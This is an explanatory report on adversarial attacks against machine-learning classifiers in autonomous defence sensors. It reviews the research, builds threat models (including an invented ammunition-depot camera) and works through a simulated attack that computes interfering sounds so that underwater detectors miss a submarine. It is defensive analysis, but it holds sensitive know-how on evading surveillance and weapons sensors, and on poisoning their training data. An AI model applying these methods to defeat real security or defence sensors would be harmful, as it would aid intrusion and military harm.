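# Security risks of machine-learning classifiers in autonomous sensors and defence systems when adversaries can manipulate the physical environment

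## How sensor classifiers work and why small changes can mislead them

An autonomous sensor detects and identifies objects without a person examining each observation. Security cameras, air-defence radars, underwater detectors and the guidance units of some weapons can work this way. The sensor identifies objects using a classifier, a model that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a set of classes. Designers increasingly use neural networks as classifiers. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers set the weights by fitting the network to labelled examples instead of writing rules for it.

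Neural classifiers do well on ordinary data, but a change too small for a person to notice can make them wrong if someone has computed it for that purpose. Researchers have studied these changes, called adversarial perturbations, since 2013 and have not eliminated the weakness. In most of this research, the experimenter edits the classifier's data directly. An adversary facing a defence sensor usually cannot reach the data and has to change what the sensor observes, such as the paint on a vehicle or the sounds around a harbour. How much a builder or buyer should worry depends on how far the laboratory findings apply to such an adversary.

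### From the scene to the action

When a camera on a harbour wall films a small boat approaching at dusk, light from the boat passes through haze and a lens onto a grid of light-sensitive cells, and electronics turn the charge in each cell into a number. A common format stores each number as one of 256 levels, so finer differences are lost. Signal-processing software then corrects the brightness, finds a region that may hold an object, cuts it out and rescales it to the fixed size that the network accepts, often 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. Radar needs more processing at this stage, which has to separate echoes from clutter before there is anything like a picture. For sound, this stage often produces a spectrogram, an image that shows how the frequency content of a signal changes with time.

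The classifier multiplies those numbers by weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this over many layers. The final output is one score per class, usually rescaled to read as a probability, such as 0.93 for boat and 0.05 for buoy. A rule then turns the scores into an action, such as alerting the guard when a score is above 0.8 or launching when it is above 0.95.

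Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, built a small version of this chain. They printed altered images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone under ordinary indoor lighting, and used software to crop and straighten the photographs before a standard image classifier labelled them. A large fraction of the altered images still fooled the classifier, although the printer and the camera had both changed the pixel values. They point out that an adversary in the physical world cannot count on setting individual pixels. Doing that reliably requires logical access, meaning direct access to the digital input, whereas physical access reaches the input only through the environment.

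### What the two kinds of error cost

A classifier produces a false negative when it misses a target and a false positive when it reports a target that is not there. Raising the threshold in the action rule gives fewer false positives but more false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse, so whoever sets the threshold is weighing one error against the other.

The consequences of an error depend on what the sensor is for. If a surveillance sensor misses an intruder, there may still be time to detect him, since he stays in view for a while and another sensor may pick him up. A single false positive does little harm (a patrol goes out and finds a fox), but after many false alarms guards tend to discount the next one. An air-defence sensor has only seconds or minutes. A false negative lets a missile or drone through to its target, and a false positive can mean firing on a friendly or civilian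 aircraft, or spending a scarce interceptor on a decoy. A weapon seeker, the sensor that steers a missile or drone in its last stretch of flight, has the least room for error. If it misses the target, the weapon is lost, and if it locks onto the wrong object, the weapon strikes that object with no later check to correct the mistake.

An opponent may want false negatives, to hide a vehicle, or false positives, to make an air-defence battery use up its interceptors. A single accuracy figure is therefore a poor measure of risk. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) makes this point more generally. It treats risk as the consequence of an event combined with its likelihood, and says that both the application and the openness of the environment contribute to it. It contrasts an autonomous weapon with a customer-service chatbot to show how the application matters.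 Outdoors, inputs vary more and there are more ways to fail.

### Discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a network give it a different, chosen label, while keeping every pixel within its legal range. They could solve this optimisation problem only approximately, but for every network and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see and produced the wrong answer. One set of photographs, all correctly classified at first, was labelled "ostrich" after such changes.

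The paper's comparison with random noise matters more for sensors than its ostrich examples. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, changes computed to mislead a network reduced its accuracy to zero with a standard deviation of only about 0.06. With random noise that had a standard deviation of 1, a network still classified 51% of the digits correctly, though they were hardly readable.

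Some of the changes also misled other networks, an effect known as transfer. Perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues computed on one small network caused errors in 20.3% of cases on a second network of a different size, while random noise of larger average size caused none. In the opposite direction the rate was only 6.6%, so transfer was far from reliable. They interpreted the misleading images as lying in "pockets", small regions of low probability that are scattered among the ordinary images and that random sampling almost never hits. Others attributed the effect of the perturbations to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

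### The linear account

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued nearly the opposite, that networks are fragile because they behave too much like simple weighted sums.

Suppose a score is the sum of 10,000 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and an adversary can change each input by at most 0.1. If the adversary raises every input that has a positive weight by 0.1 and lowers every input that has a negative weight by 0.1, each change adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the score. Together, the changes raise it by 10,000 × 0.001 = 10.

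If a coin flip instead decides the direction of each change, every input still moves by 0.1, but about half the contributions are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel. The standard deviation of the total is √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1. The worst-case change is therefore 100 times as effective as a typical random change of the same size, a ratio equal to the square root of the number of inputs.

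With n inputs, weights of average size m and a permitted change of ε per input, the worst case moves the score by ε·m·n. Random changes typically move it by about ε·m·√n when the weights are of similar size. The worst-case effect therefore grows with n even though the limit on each change stays fixed. For a standard network image of 150,528 numbers, the worst case would move the score about 388 times as far as random changes typically do.

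If the score in this example is 1 above the decision threshold, a coordinated change of just over 0.01 per input pushes it across. Random changes of 0.1 per input, ten times as large, would push it across only if their combined effect fell ten standard deviations from its mean. The chance of that is below one in 10²¹, too small for any test programme to observe it.

Goodfellow and colleagues noted that designers deliberately build deep networks from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train, although a whole network is not a weighted sum. They predicted that a one-step attack, exact for a linear model, would also damage deep networks, and their tests confirmed this. Changing a photograph by the smallest step in an 8-bit image altered the label a large classifier gave it. On handwritten digits, a larger change that left the digits readable made one network misclassify 89.4% of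 the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The weakness is not peculiar to deep networks, since a linear model that told 3s from 7s went from 1.6% errors to 99%, but this result does not show whether simpler models are less fragile in practice.

### Why noise tests do not show security

Engineers commonly test a sensor by adding noise to its input and checking that its answers stay the same. This is a sensible test of how the sensor will handle a poor signal, but the arithmetic above suggests that it reveals almost nothing about resistance to an adversary. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a theorem to this effect and checked it on real networks.

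The theorem concerns a single input, made up of n numbers, and a flat decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes. Suppose the boundary is at distance d from the input and a tester makes random changes of size up to r, where r is at least d. The chance that one random change crosses the boundary is at most ½(1 − d²/r²)^(n/2). For fixed d and r, this bound shrinks exponentially as n grows, even if r is much larger than d. Further theorems extend the result to moderately curved boundaries.

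Sutton and colleagues first ran a simple attack on each image to find a small change that flipped the answer. Then they tried 2,000 random changes per image, up to several times as large, and counted the image as flipped if any of them changed the answer. The first three rows below give medians over two-class problems, and the last two come from networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes.

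| Test images | Inputs | Flipped by the computed change | Of those, flipped by noise up to 5 times as large | Of those, flipped by noise up to 10 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet photographs, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | not run | 2.5% |
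| ImageNet photographs, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | not run | 1.4% |

The results match the direction of the theorem's prediction better than its size. For 3,072 inputs and noise ten times the shortest route, the formula gives a chance of about one in ten million per draw, so 2,000 draws should almost never succeed, but they succeeded on 40.6% of the small photographs. Either real boundaries are not flat over that distance or they lie closer than the simple attack found, and Sutton and colleagues note that the attack gives only an upper limit on the distance. Noise of that size also comes close to ruining a small picture. But the gap widens with the number of inputs, as the theory predicts, and it is the larger images that resemble the output of a modern sensor. Even when the draws succeeded, few of them worked. For one picture of an aeroplane, 4 of the 2,000 did, so a tester who tried twenty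 noisy copies would very probably have found no error.

The separation between classes that makes a classifier accurate also makes its weakness harder to find with random noise. In a simplified model with a gap between the two classes, the rate at which random noise exposed the weakness fell towards zero as the number of inputs grew. Without a gap, the rate did not vanish however many inputs there were.

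Training classifiers on noisy images does not protect them much against attack. Sutton and colleagues trained networks on small photographs with added noise and found little change in the share of images whose classification an attack could change. At a medium noise level, that share fell from 87% to 74% for telling aeroplanes from cars but rose from 90% to 98% for telling birds from cats, and accuracy dropped in both cases. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues similarly found that networks trained with random noise still got 86% and 90% of the attacked digits wrong. Noise averages out across the weights, so it seldom produces the hard cases in either training or testing.

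### Rival explanations

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear account as generally accepted, but support for it has since weakened. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) mapped where a network is linear and found that the adversarial image tends to lie many linear pieces away from the original, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear across the whole change. The example with 10,000 inputs still holds for weighted sums, and the gap between random and worst-case changes has been measured, whatever its cause, but whether linearity explains adversarial examples in deep networks is in doubt.

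*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes classifiers' vulnerability to small changes to the data. The paper defines a feature as any number computed from the input. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if that correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network learns faint patterns that predict the label, even though people cannot perceive them and a small change can reverse them.

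The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used a training set that looks plainly mislabelled to any person. Each image was perturbed slightly until a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then relabelled as that class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network was trained on this set and tested on normal, correctly labelled pictures. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%, it scored 63.3% when the false labels were random and 43.7% when each class always received the same false label, against 95.3% for ordinary training. The 43.7% result is the stronger evidence, because the visible content of those training images pointed consistently to the wrong answer. The perturbations must have carried real information about the classes.

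This also explains transfer, since two networks that learn from similar data will find similar faint patterns. It probably does not explain everything, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged, because some perturbations exploit no useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the features are as useful as ordinary ones. If they were, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

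A second explanation is geometric. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, and estimates how many independent directions that set extends in. For a standard network on CIFAR-10, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, whereas natural photographs of one class vary in roughly 10 to 20 directions. If the inputs classified as "cat" extend in nearly every direction, then every picture of a truck is close to one of them. Across 18 networks, those whose sets extended in fewer directions resisted attack better, though even the most robust were far above the figure for natural photographs. This evidence is correlational, and the paper makes a causal argument only for a toy model. The comparison with photographs is also somewhat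 uneven, because people recognise noisy and redrawn cats too, so the set of images that humans would accept as cats is larger than the set of natural photographs.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, looked inside the network instead. Networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions to hold them, an arrangement called superposition, so features overlap and activating one slightly activates others. An adversary can combine many of these slight activations. In toy models that squeezed 100 features into 20 units, more overlap generally meant more vulnerability, and training against attacks reduced the overlap. In a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether training against attacks reduced overlap, and only through an indirect measure. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*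 (2025) concludes that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026) traces the reduced overlap back to the data: training against attacks discards the faint features, which leaves fewer to store. It still calls the origin of adversarial examples an open question.

This dispute matters when deciding whether to replace a network. If the main cause is faint features in the data, switching to another network trained on similar data adds little protection, because the new one will have the same weakness. Switching adds more protection if the main cause is blind spots in individual networks. Experiments so far show that both causes contribute, but not how much each contributes for any particular sensor.

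### An opponent who picks the input

Ordinary users can tolerate a classifier that is wrong on one view in a thousand, because they rarely encounter the error. An opponent who has found the misclassified view can present it every time. Tan and colleagues observe that accuracy on a held-out test set predicts performance only if the data in service resemble the training data, and in defence an opponent has a motive to make sure that they do not. Most acceptance figures report the average error rate, which describes performance under conditions that the opponent is trying to avoid.

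An error rate that would be excellent in commerce may be unacceptable in a weapon, because a shop can refund a customer, but nobody can undo a missile strike on a bus.

Autonomy also removes a human check that the laboratory results depend on. Researchers know the classifier is wrong because a truck in an image with a small adversarial perturbation still looks like a truck to a person. A guard who sees that image labelled "empty road" has a fair chance of noticing the error. The chance is smaller with a radar return, which few people can read by eye, or when the guard has only a few seconds to decide. Tan and colleagues also warn about people who fail to question a system's predictions. Without a person checking, the system can rely only on the classifier's own confidence, which was 97.6% on the wrong answers in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment.

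## Setting out what the adversary can do

Adversaries can choose the input to some sensors more freely than others, so a builder or buyer needs a threat model before judging any attack or defence. A threat model is a written statement of the adversary's goals, knowledge, capabilities and resources. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) observed that researchers and security staff mean different things by the term. Researchers declare a threat model, much as a mathematician states an assumption, while security staff develop theirs by investigating what adversaries can do or have done. A threat model for a fielded sensor needs to be based on investigation, and its author should mark any entry that lacks evidence as assumed.

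### Where the adversary gets in

Bassett, Van Dellen and Austin (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals*, treat physical access as a weaker assumption about the adversary than logical access to the digital input, because a physical perturbation, such as paint or sound, is harder to construct than a digital one. In their example, an interfering sound has to travel through seawater to an underwater detector and stay within a band of frequencies that a real loudspeaker could emit.

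Getting logical access to a defence sensor usually means breaking into a network. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study of military sensors by the US research organisation RAND, therefore assumes that the adversary works through the physical environment. It adds that anyone already inside the network could launch more destructive attacks than fooling a classifier. Such an intruder might still prefer to alter the images subtly to stay hidden, but ordinary computer security has to deal with both kinds of attack.

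In a poisoning attack, the adversary tampers with the training data, so the fault is already in the model's weights when the sensor enters service. In a backdoor attack, the adversary adds a pattern to some training images and later shows the same pattern to the finished sensor. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks, that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

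Physical access can let an adversary poison training data without a break-in. Spring and colleagues list poisoning data that will later be collected for training as one way to attack through the physical environment. If the owner retrains a sensor on its own recordings, anything an adversary puts in front of it may end up in the next training set. The adversary would not control the labels, but Vassilev and colleagues describe clean-label poisoning, a class of attacks that does not require such control. A threat model should therefore state where the training data come from and who labels them.

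### What the adversary loses and keeps outdoors

Adversaries who work through the environment control neither individual pixels nor the viewpoint. Zhang and colleagues point out that people under surveillance cannot choose the angle or scale at which an aircraft films them. In the researchers' trial with a vehicle, printed patterns stopped working as the drone climbed. Adversaries usually do not control the timing either. Someone who paints a roof does not know when, or in what light, the next picture will be taken. The attack therefore has to work over a range of distances, angles and lighting, and Vassilev and colleagues describe a technique for computing perturbations that remain effective across such changes.

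If nobody is looking, however, these adversaries can change the scene as much as they like, which the usual laboratory rules forbid. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with the stop sign, a common example in papers on attacking self-driving cars. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning, whereas computing a subtle pattern for it takes expertise, and the pattern may not work on the car's actual model. Knocking it over also works from every angle and in any light, and signs already get knocked over by accident.

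Laboratory success rates therefore overstate the risk where an attack depends on setting individual pixels, and understate it where a large, obvious change would be enough.

### The entries one by one

An adversary may want to hide an object, have it mislabelled as a particular thing, or cause false alarms. To hide a truck, the adversary only needs the classifier to label it as anything other than "truck", which Gilmer and colleagues call an untargeted attack. Passing the truck off as an ambulance is a targeted attack and is normally harder, because fewer wrong labels will work. Zhang and colleagues studied only hiding and left decoys for later work, so their generally reassuring conclusions do not extend to false alarms. The entry should also record any way to achieve the same goal without a classification error, such as cutting the sensor's power cable.

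The adversary's means are the things it can place, wear, paint or emit, within limits on area, weight or power. A disguised object also has to keep working, so a disguised missile launcher must still be able to drive and launch. Gilmer and colleagues sort adversaries by what they have to preserve. The last column of the table below adds a sensor example for each of their five classes.

| Class of input | What the adversary has to preserve | Example from Gilmer and colleagues | Possible sensor case |
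|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input has to look unchanged | None that they found compelling | An analyst compares today's image of a parked aircraft with yesterday's |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input has to keep its content, but may look altered | Pirated broadcast of a boxing match | A ship has to stay recognisable to its own side |
| Non-suspicious input | Any input, if it looks ordinary to people | Disguised face at a guarded entrance | A van has to pass a patrol before it reaches the camera |
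| Content-constrained input | Any input that carries the payload | Spam and malware | Any truck that can still carry its load |
| Unconstrained input | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone | A decoy in front of an unattended sensor |

The need for concealment depends on who is watching and what they know. Gilmer and colleagues describe guards who make sure every visitor's face is visible but do not know everyone on the list of banned people. An intruder can wear any disguise that looks like a real face, because the guards have never seen the intruder's undisguised face and cannot tell how much the disguise changes it. The entry should state who the observers are, when they look, and whether they have an earlier view for comparison.

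An adversary's control over the viewing angle and distance varies between sensors. A camera bolted to a gatepost always has the same view, so an adversary can photograph the site, work out the angle and rehearse. The adversary can predict much less about the view from a drone that sets its own height and course.

The number of tries matters because in many attacks the adversary learns from the model's outputs. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries when the adversary can query the model. Few adversaries could approach a guarded fence a thousand times, and they would also have to see how the system responded, for instance by watching whether a patrol comes out. Someone who buys or captures the same sensor can run the queries in a workshop, so the entry should count tries against copies separately.

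Repeated attempts also help an adversary who does no computation. In what Gilmer and colleagues call a test set attack, the adversary presents ordinary inputs and waits for a natural error. If a sensor misses 5% of intruders at random, an intruder who makes 14 independent approaches has a 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%, chance of getting past it at least once. This calculation assumes that the intruder can keep trying after being detected.

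It also matters who moves first. If the attacker commits to a method first, the defender can collect examples and train on them, which Gilmer and colleagues consider a significant advantage. With a fielded sensor, the defender usually commits first, by installing fixed weights that the adversary can study until the next update. The threat model should therefore include the interval between updates.

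Adversaries often choose an attack by how much effort it takes. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial ones, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing perturbations. The sample probably favours crude methods, because it excluded attacks good enough to make the detector confidently wrong. Even so, it shows that real adversaries with a financial motive use simple methods when these work.

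### When a limit on size makes sense

Most published defences assume that the adversary receives an ordinary input and may change it only slightly. The adversary seeks the change δ that maximises the loss L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where x is the input, y is its correct label, ‖δ‖ is a measure of the change's size, such as the largest change to any one pixel, and ε is the limit on that size. The loss grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers that use these rules, but when they looked for a real product or system in which an attacker would have to follow them, they found none. Attackers may gain from being less conspicuous, but if a small change fails, they can make a larger one or start from a different object.

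The usual measures of how much an image has changed also match human perception poorly. Shifting a whole photograph by one pixel is barely visible but counts as a large change, and two images at equal distance from an original can look very different in quality.

Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defended network then available for handwritten digits, which its makers had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. When they altered only the background and left every digit legible, the network misclassified all of them. They could also fool it without any knowledge of the model by drawing a single random line across the image, which took a median of six tries.

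Ian Goodfellow, one of the authors, dissented from part of this argument in the same paper. His co-authors held that a defence that raises the error rate on ordinary inputs should count as making a system less secure. He replied that in security the number of errors matters less than whether an adversary can find them easily, repeat them, and use them against many models. Whether to use a hardened model then depends on how often inputs are attacked. If it loses accuracy *a* on ordinary inputs and gains accuracy *b* on attacked ones, it is the better choice when the attacked share exceeds a/(a + b). For one hardened model, the threshold was 7.1%. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which is not true in a weapon, and assumes that attackers keep to the size limit.

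Spring and colleagues argue that the limit suits logical access badly because computer permissions are usually all or nothing, so someone who can write to a file can change all of it. They grant that the limit makes the mathematics tractable and has helped researchers understand how these models behave. They think it probably applies to physical attacks only where someone has measured such a limit or where another security mechanism, such as human guards, enforces it.

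A threat model for a sensor can reasonably limit the size of the adversary's changes if its author can identify what imposes the limit, such as an analyst who compares successive images, a loudspeaker with a known maximum power, or a patrol that would stop a strangely painted van. The limit should then be in physical units, such as square metres or decibels at the source, because the adversary does not work in pixel values. Nothing imposes such a limit in front of an unattended camera on an empty road, so a proof that its classifier withstands small changes gives little assurance against what someone could do there.

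### How much knowledge is worth

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the target model, and a black-box attacker has no access to it. Most real adversaries fall between the two. They may know the maker, guess the type of network from published research, or obtain similar training images. Zhang and colleagues measured how much each piece of knowledge helped an attacker, using the CIFAR-10 dataset of small photographs.

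The target was a simple neural network that classified 73% of clean images correctly. The attacker used the one-step method that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, could change every pixel, and altered 10,000 images that the target had never seen. Except in the white-box case, the attacker had to train a substitute model, compute the perturbations on it and rely on them also fooling the target. When the attacker was not given a fact, it guessed wrongly.

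| What the attacker had | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of the model (white-box) | 65 | 8% |
| The training data and the architecture | 63 | 10% |
| The architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| The training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Neither (black-box) | 55 | 18% |

Architecture here means the network's layout without its weights. The guess was only slightly wrong, since the substitute differed from the target only in size. When Zhang and colleagues also blurred the black-box attacker's training images to imitate a different camera, accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%.

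An attacker with neither the data nor the architecture did about 85% of the damage possible with an exact copy of the network. Guessing would score 10%, so little accuracy was left to lose in any row. With only one network and one dataset tested, the one-point gap between knowing only the architecture and knowing only the data is too small to show which helps an attacker more.

The experiment favoured the attacker in several ways. CIFAR-10 is much simpler than the output of a fielded sensor, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that its uniformity may have made the substitute very similar to the target. The target was also weak, since public models score much higher than 73% on the same pictures. Most importantly, the attacker delivered every perturbation digitally, so the figures measure how much an attacker loses by not knowing the model but exclude any loss in the physical environment. Zhang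 and colleagues warn that results will vary from case to case and recommend that the US Department of Defense repeat the measurement on its production models.

Other transfer rates support the warning. Transfer between Szegedy and colleagues' two small networks was much less reliable, and a 2021 attack on speaker recognition, which Zhang and colleagues cite, transferred to other models and datasets in 34% to 68% of tests.

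By 2025, Vassilev and colleagues treated transfer as an established method. They describe attackers who train several substitutes together without ever querying the target, and say that success depends mainly on the target's inherent vulnerability and the substitute's complexity. They also report that researchers evaded a commercial email-protection system using a substitute they had trained. This shows that transfer works against a product whose internals are secret, but an email reaches its filter unchanged. A perturbation aimed at an unknown sensor has to remain effective despite both the environment and the change of model, and the success rate under one of these conditions is a poor guide to the rate under both. Until someone has measured both on the actual sensor, it is safer to assume that transfer will sometimes work.

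### Placing the threat in the NIST taxonomy

Buyers and suppliers can use the taxonomy in NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) to give attacks common names. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals are to make the system unavailable, to make it give wrong results (an integrity violation), or to extract private information. For a sensor classifier, the central category is evasion (NISTAML.022), which means altering the inputs to a deployed system to change its output. Black-box evasion is listed separately as NISTAML.025. Data poisoning and backdoor poisoning cover interference with training, and model extraction covers attempts to learn a model's details by querying it. Anyone citing the identifiers should take them from the section headings, because the publication's web page lists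 an error on the page where the index of identifiers begins.

The NIST taxonomy lists six capabilities: control of the training data, of the model, of the test data and of the source code, the ability to query the model, and a restriction on control over training labels. None of them distinguishes physical from logical access. Someone who edits a file and someone who repaints a truck both have "testing data control", and physically realisable attacks appear only as a topic under white-box evasion. A threat statement that cites only NISTAML.022 therefore omits whether the adversary has physical or logical access, the most important fact for a sensor in the field.

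The term "black-box" is also ambiguous. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they use interfaces that are open in normal use. An online service has such an interface, but a camera on a depot fence does not. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the black-box attacker could not query the target at all. A contract that uses the term should therefore specify whether the attacker can query the classifier.

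### A threat statement for an invented sensor

Zhang and colleagues recommend that a threat assessment cover four questions: whether the adversary wants to interfere with the mission or system, what the adversary can plausibly do to influence the system's outputs, what that would cost the adversary, and what countermeasures the defender has and at what cost. The example below applies these questions to an imaginary camera on a mast beside the track to an ammunition depot. Its classifier distinguishes people, vehicles and animals, and sends alerts to a guardroom ten minutes away. The guards see a still picture with each alert, but nobody watches the live view. The owner retrains the classifier every six months on recordings from the site.

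Thieves and foreign intelligence services both have reason to interfere. Thieves cut the fence twice last year, and a foreign intelligence service would value an inventory of the depot. Both would want to reach the fence without causing an alert. The intelligence service might also provoke false alarms for weeks beforehand so that the guards respond more slowly.

*What could they plausibly do?*

| Entry | Statement | Basis |
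|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hide a person or small vehicle for the four minutes from the road to the fence, or wear out the guards with false alarms | Last year's thefts; false alarms assumed |
| Access | Physical; some influence on training through the site recordings | Network audit; retraining procedure |
| Knowledge | Camera model and field of view, probable type of network; not the weights | Camera visible from the road; the rest assumed |
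| Means | Whatever four people can carry, wear or fix to a vehicle | Traces left by the thieves |
| Concealment | Must look ordinary to drivers on the public road; no need for it on the track | Guard roster |
| Geometry | Fixed view, open to rehearsal; distance falls from 200 to 20 metres; no control of weather | Site survey |
| Tries | About one a week, with the patrol's response visible from the road; unlimited on a purchased camera, but without the site's weights | Assumed |
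| NIST category | Black-box evasion (NISTAML.025), by physical means and with few queries; clean-label poisoning | Follows from the entries above |

The thieves could use crude cover or wait for fog with almost no money or effort. A computed pattern would take a specialist, a purchased camera and several weeks, and it might still fail if the site's classifier has different weights from the purchased camera's. The thieves have no reason to attempt this while cover works. The intelligence service has the resources to do so, and would have a reason to if the guards began to watch the track and obvious cover became risky.

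The owner could have a guard spend twenty minutes a shift checking the live view at unpredictable times. Intruders could then no longer rely on going unseen and would have to look ordinary on the track as well. A buried vibration sensor would detect people whatever they wear, but it would require a trench and deer would set off some false alarms. Having someone review the recordings before each retraining would make poisoning harder and take about two days a year. The owner should revise the statement after any intrusion, any theft of a camera of the same model, or any change to the guard roster.

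## Worked case: an underwater detector and an interfering sound

Bassett and colleagues, at the US Naval Postgraduate School, simulated an attack on an acoustic classifier by an adversary with only physical access. In their scenario, a submarine tries to pass a fixed underwater detector unnoticed. An interferer, a separate sound source that the adversary controls, emits a signal at the same time. The detector receives both sounds mixed with noise, turns one second of the mixture into a spectrogram and passes that image to a neural network, which predicts whether a submarine is present.

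### The problem in symbols

Let g(t) be the sound that the submarine emits at time t, and f(t) the sound that the interferer emits. The adversary takes g as given and chooses f. Let u(x, t) be the sound pressure at place x and time t, so a detector at position x_d receives s(t) = u(x_d, t). The adversary's problem is then to

- maximise L(Φ(ŝ), y) over all signals f,
- where ŝ = 10 log₁₀|STFT(s)|² is the spectrogram in decibels,
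- subject to ∂²u/∂t² = c²∇²u + f(t)·δ(x − x_i) + g(t)·δ(x − x_s),
- with no part of f outside a permitted band of frequencies.

Φ is the network, y is the correct label, and L is the loss. STFT is the short-time Fourier transform, which cuts the sound into short windows and measures how much of each frequency each window contains.

The third line is the wave equation, with c as the speed of sound. The term ∇²u measures how far the pressure at a point lies below the pressure around it. It pulls the pressure at each point towards that of its surroundings, which is how a disturbance spreads. The two δ terms add the sounds of the interferer at x_i and the submarine at x_s.

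Instead of the usual limit on the size of the change, the interfering sound is constrained by the wave equation and the loudspeaker's frequency band. It has no maximum loudness. Bassett and colleagues kept the signals small by starting each search from silence and stopping soon after the network's output changed.

### Why the water does not protect the detector

The wave equation is linear, so doubling the interferer's signal doubles its contribution at the detector, and two sounds emitted together arrive as the sum of what each would have produced alone. A precisely computed signal may therefore still work, even though sound spreads, weakens and overlaps with other sound on its way to the detector.

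Suppose that the interferer emits a click of height 1, and the detector receives 0.5 and then, one time step later, an echo of 0.2. If the interferer emits a click of height 2 followed by one of height −1, the detector receives

- 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 at the first step,
- 2 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.5 = −0.1 at the second,
- −1 × 0.2 = −0.2 at the third.

The submarine's sound adds to these numbers without changing the interferer's contribution. Any signal is a series of clicks of different heights, so for fixed positions, the response to a single click is enough to predict the effect of any sound the interferer emits. If h is that response, the interferer's contribution to the received sound at step k is the sum of h_j·f_(k−j) over all delays j.

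Bassett and colleagues therefore solved the wave problem once and reused the solution. Calculating a network's response to a candidate signal then took a tenth of a second or less, compared with almost seven seconds when they repeated the water simulation for each signal. They computed about 2,400 interfering signals in a few hours. The decibel conversion and the network are nonlinear, but an adversary with a copy of the network can run both and calculate how a small change in the emitted signal would affect the loss.

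The simulation left out echoes from the surface and the seabed. These would make the response h longer and more complicated, but the same sum would still apply. A complicated site therefore protects the detector only to the extent that the adversary does not know h, or that h changes before the adversary can use it, for instance because waves move the surface.

The shortcut requires the detector to stay in one place, though the submarine and the interferer may move. It therefore applies to a hydrophone (an underwater microphone) fixed to the seabed, but not to one on a drifting buoy. Bassett and colleagues expect that with a more realistic model of the sea, each wave calculation could take several hours on specialised hardware. An adversary who needed the calculation only once would face a much smaller burden than one who had to repeat it for every candidate signal.

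### The experiment

The simulated water was a two-dimensional square, 100 m on each side. Each source emitted a pure tone at one of 80 frequencies from 10 to 800 Hz. Tones at or below 400 Hz counted as the hostile submarine and higher tones as harmless. Bassett and colleagues calculated what the detector would receive for each tone and added random noise to produce 3,200 spectrograms for training and 800 for validation.

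They took three standard image networks pretrained on 1.2 million photographs and retrained only the final layers on spectrograms. For every validation spectrogram that a network classified correctly, they computed an interfering signal to reverse the classification. The last column of the table gives the percentages as counts.

| Network | Accuracy without interferer | Accuracy with interferer | Correct answers out of 800, before and after |
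|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.75% | 0% | 782, then 0 |
| GoogLeNet | 97.50% | 0% | 780, then 0 |
| VGG-19 | 95.88% | 0.125% | 767, then 1 |

The attack failed once in 2,329 attempts. The scenario is about hiding a submarine, but half of the validation tones were harmless, so the interferer could also cause false alarms by making a harmless source look hostile almost every time.

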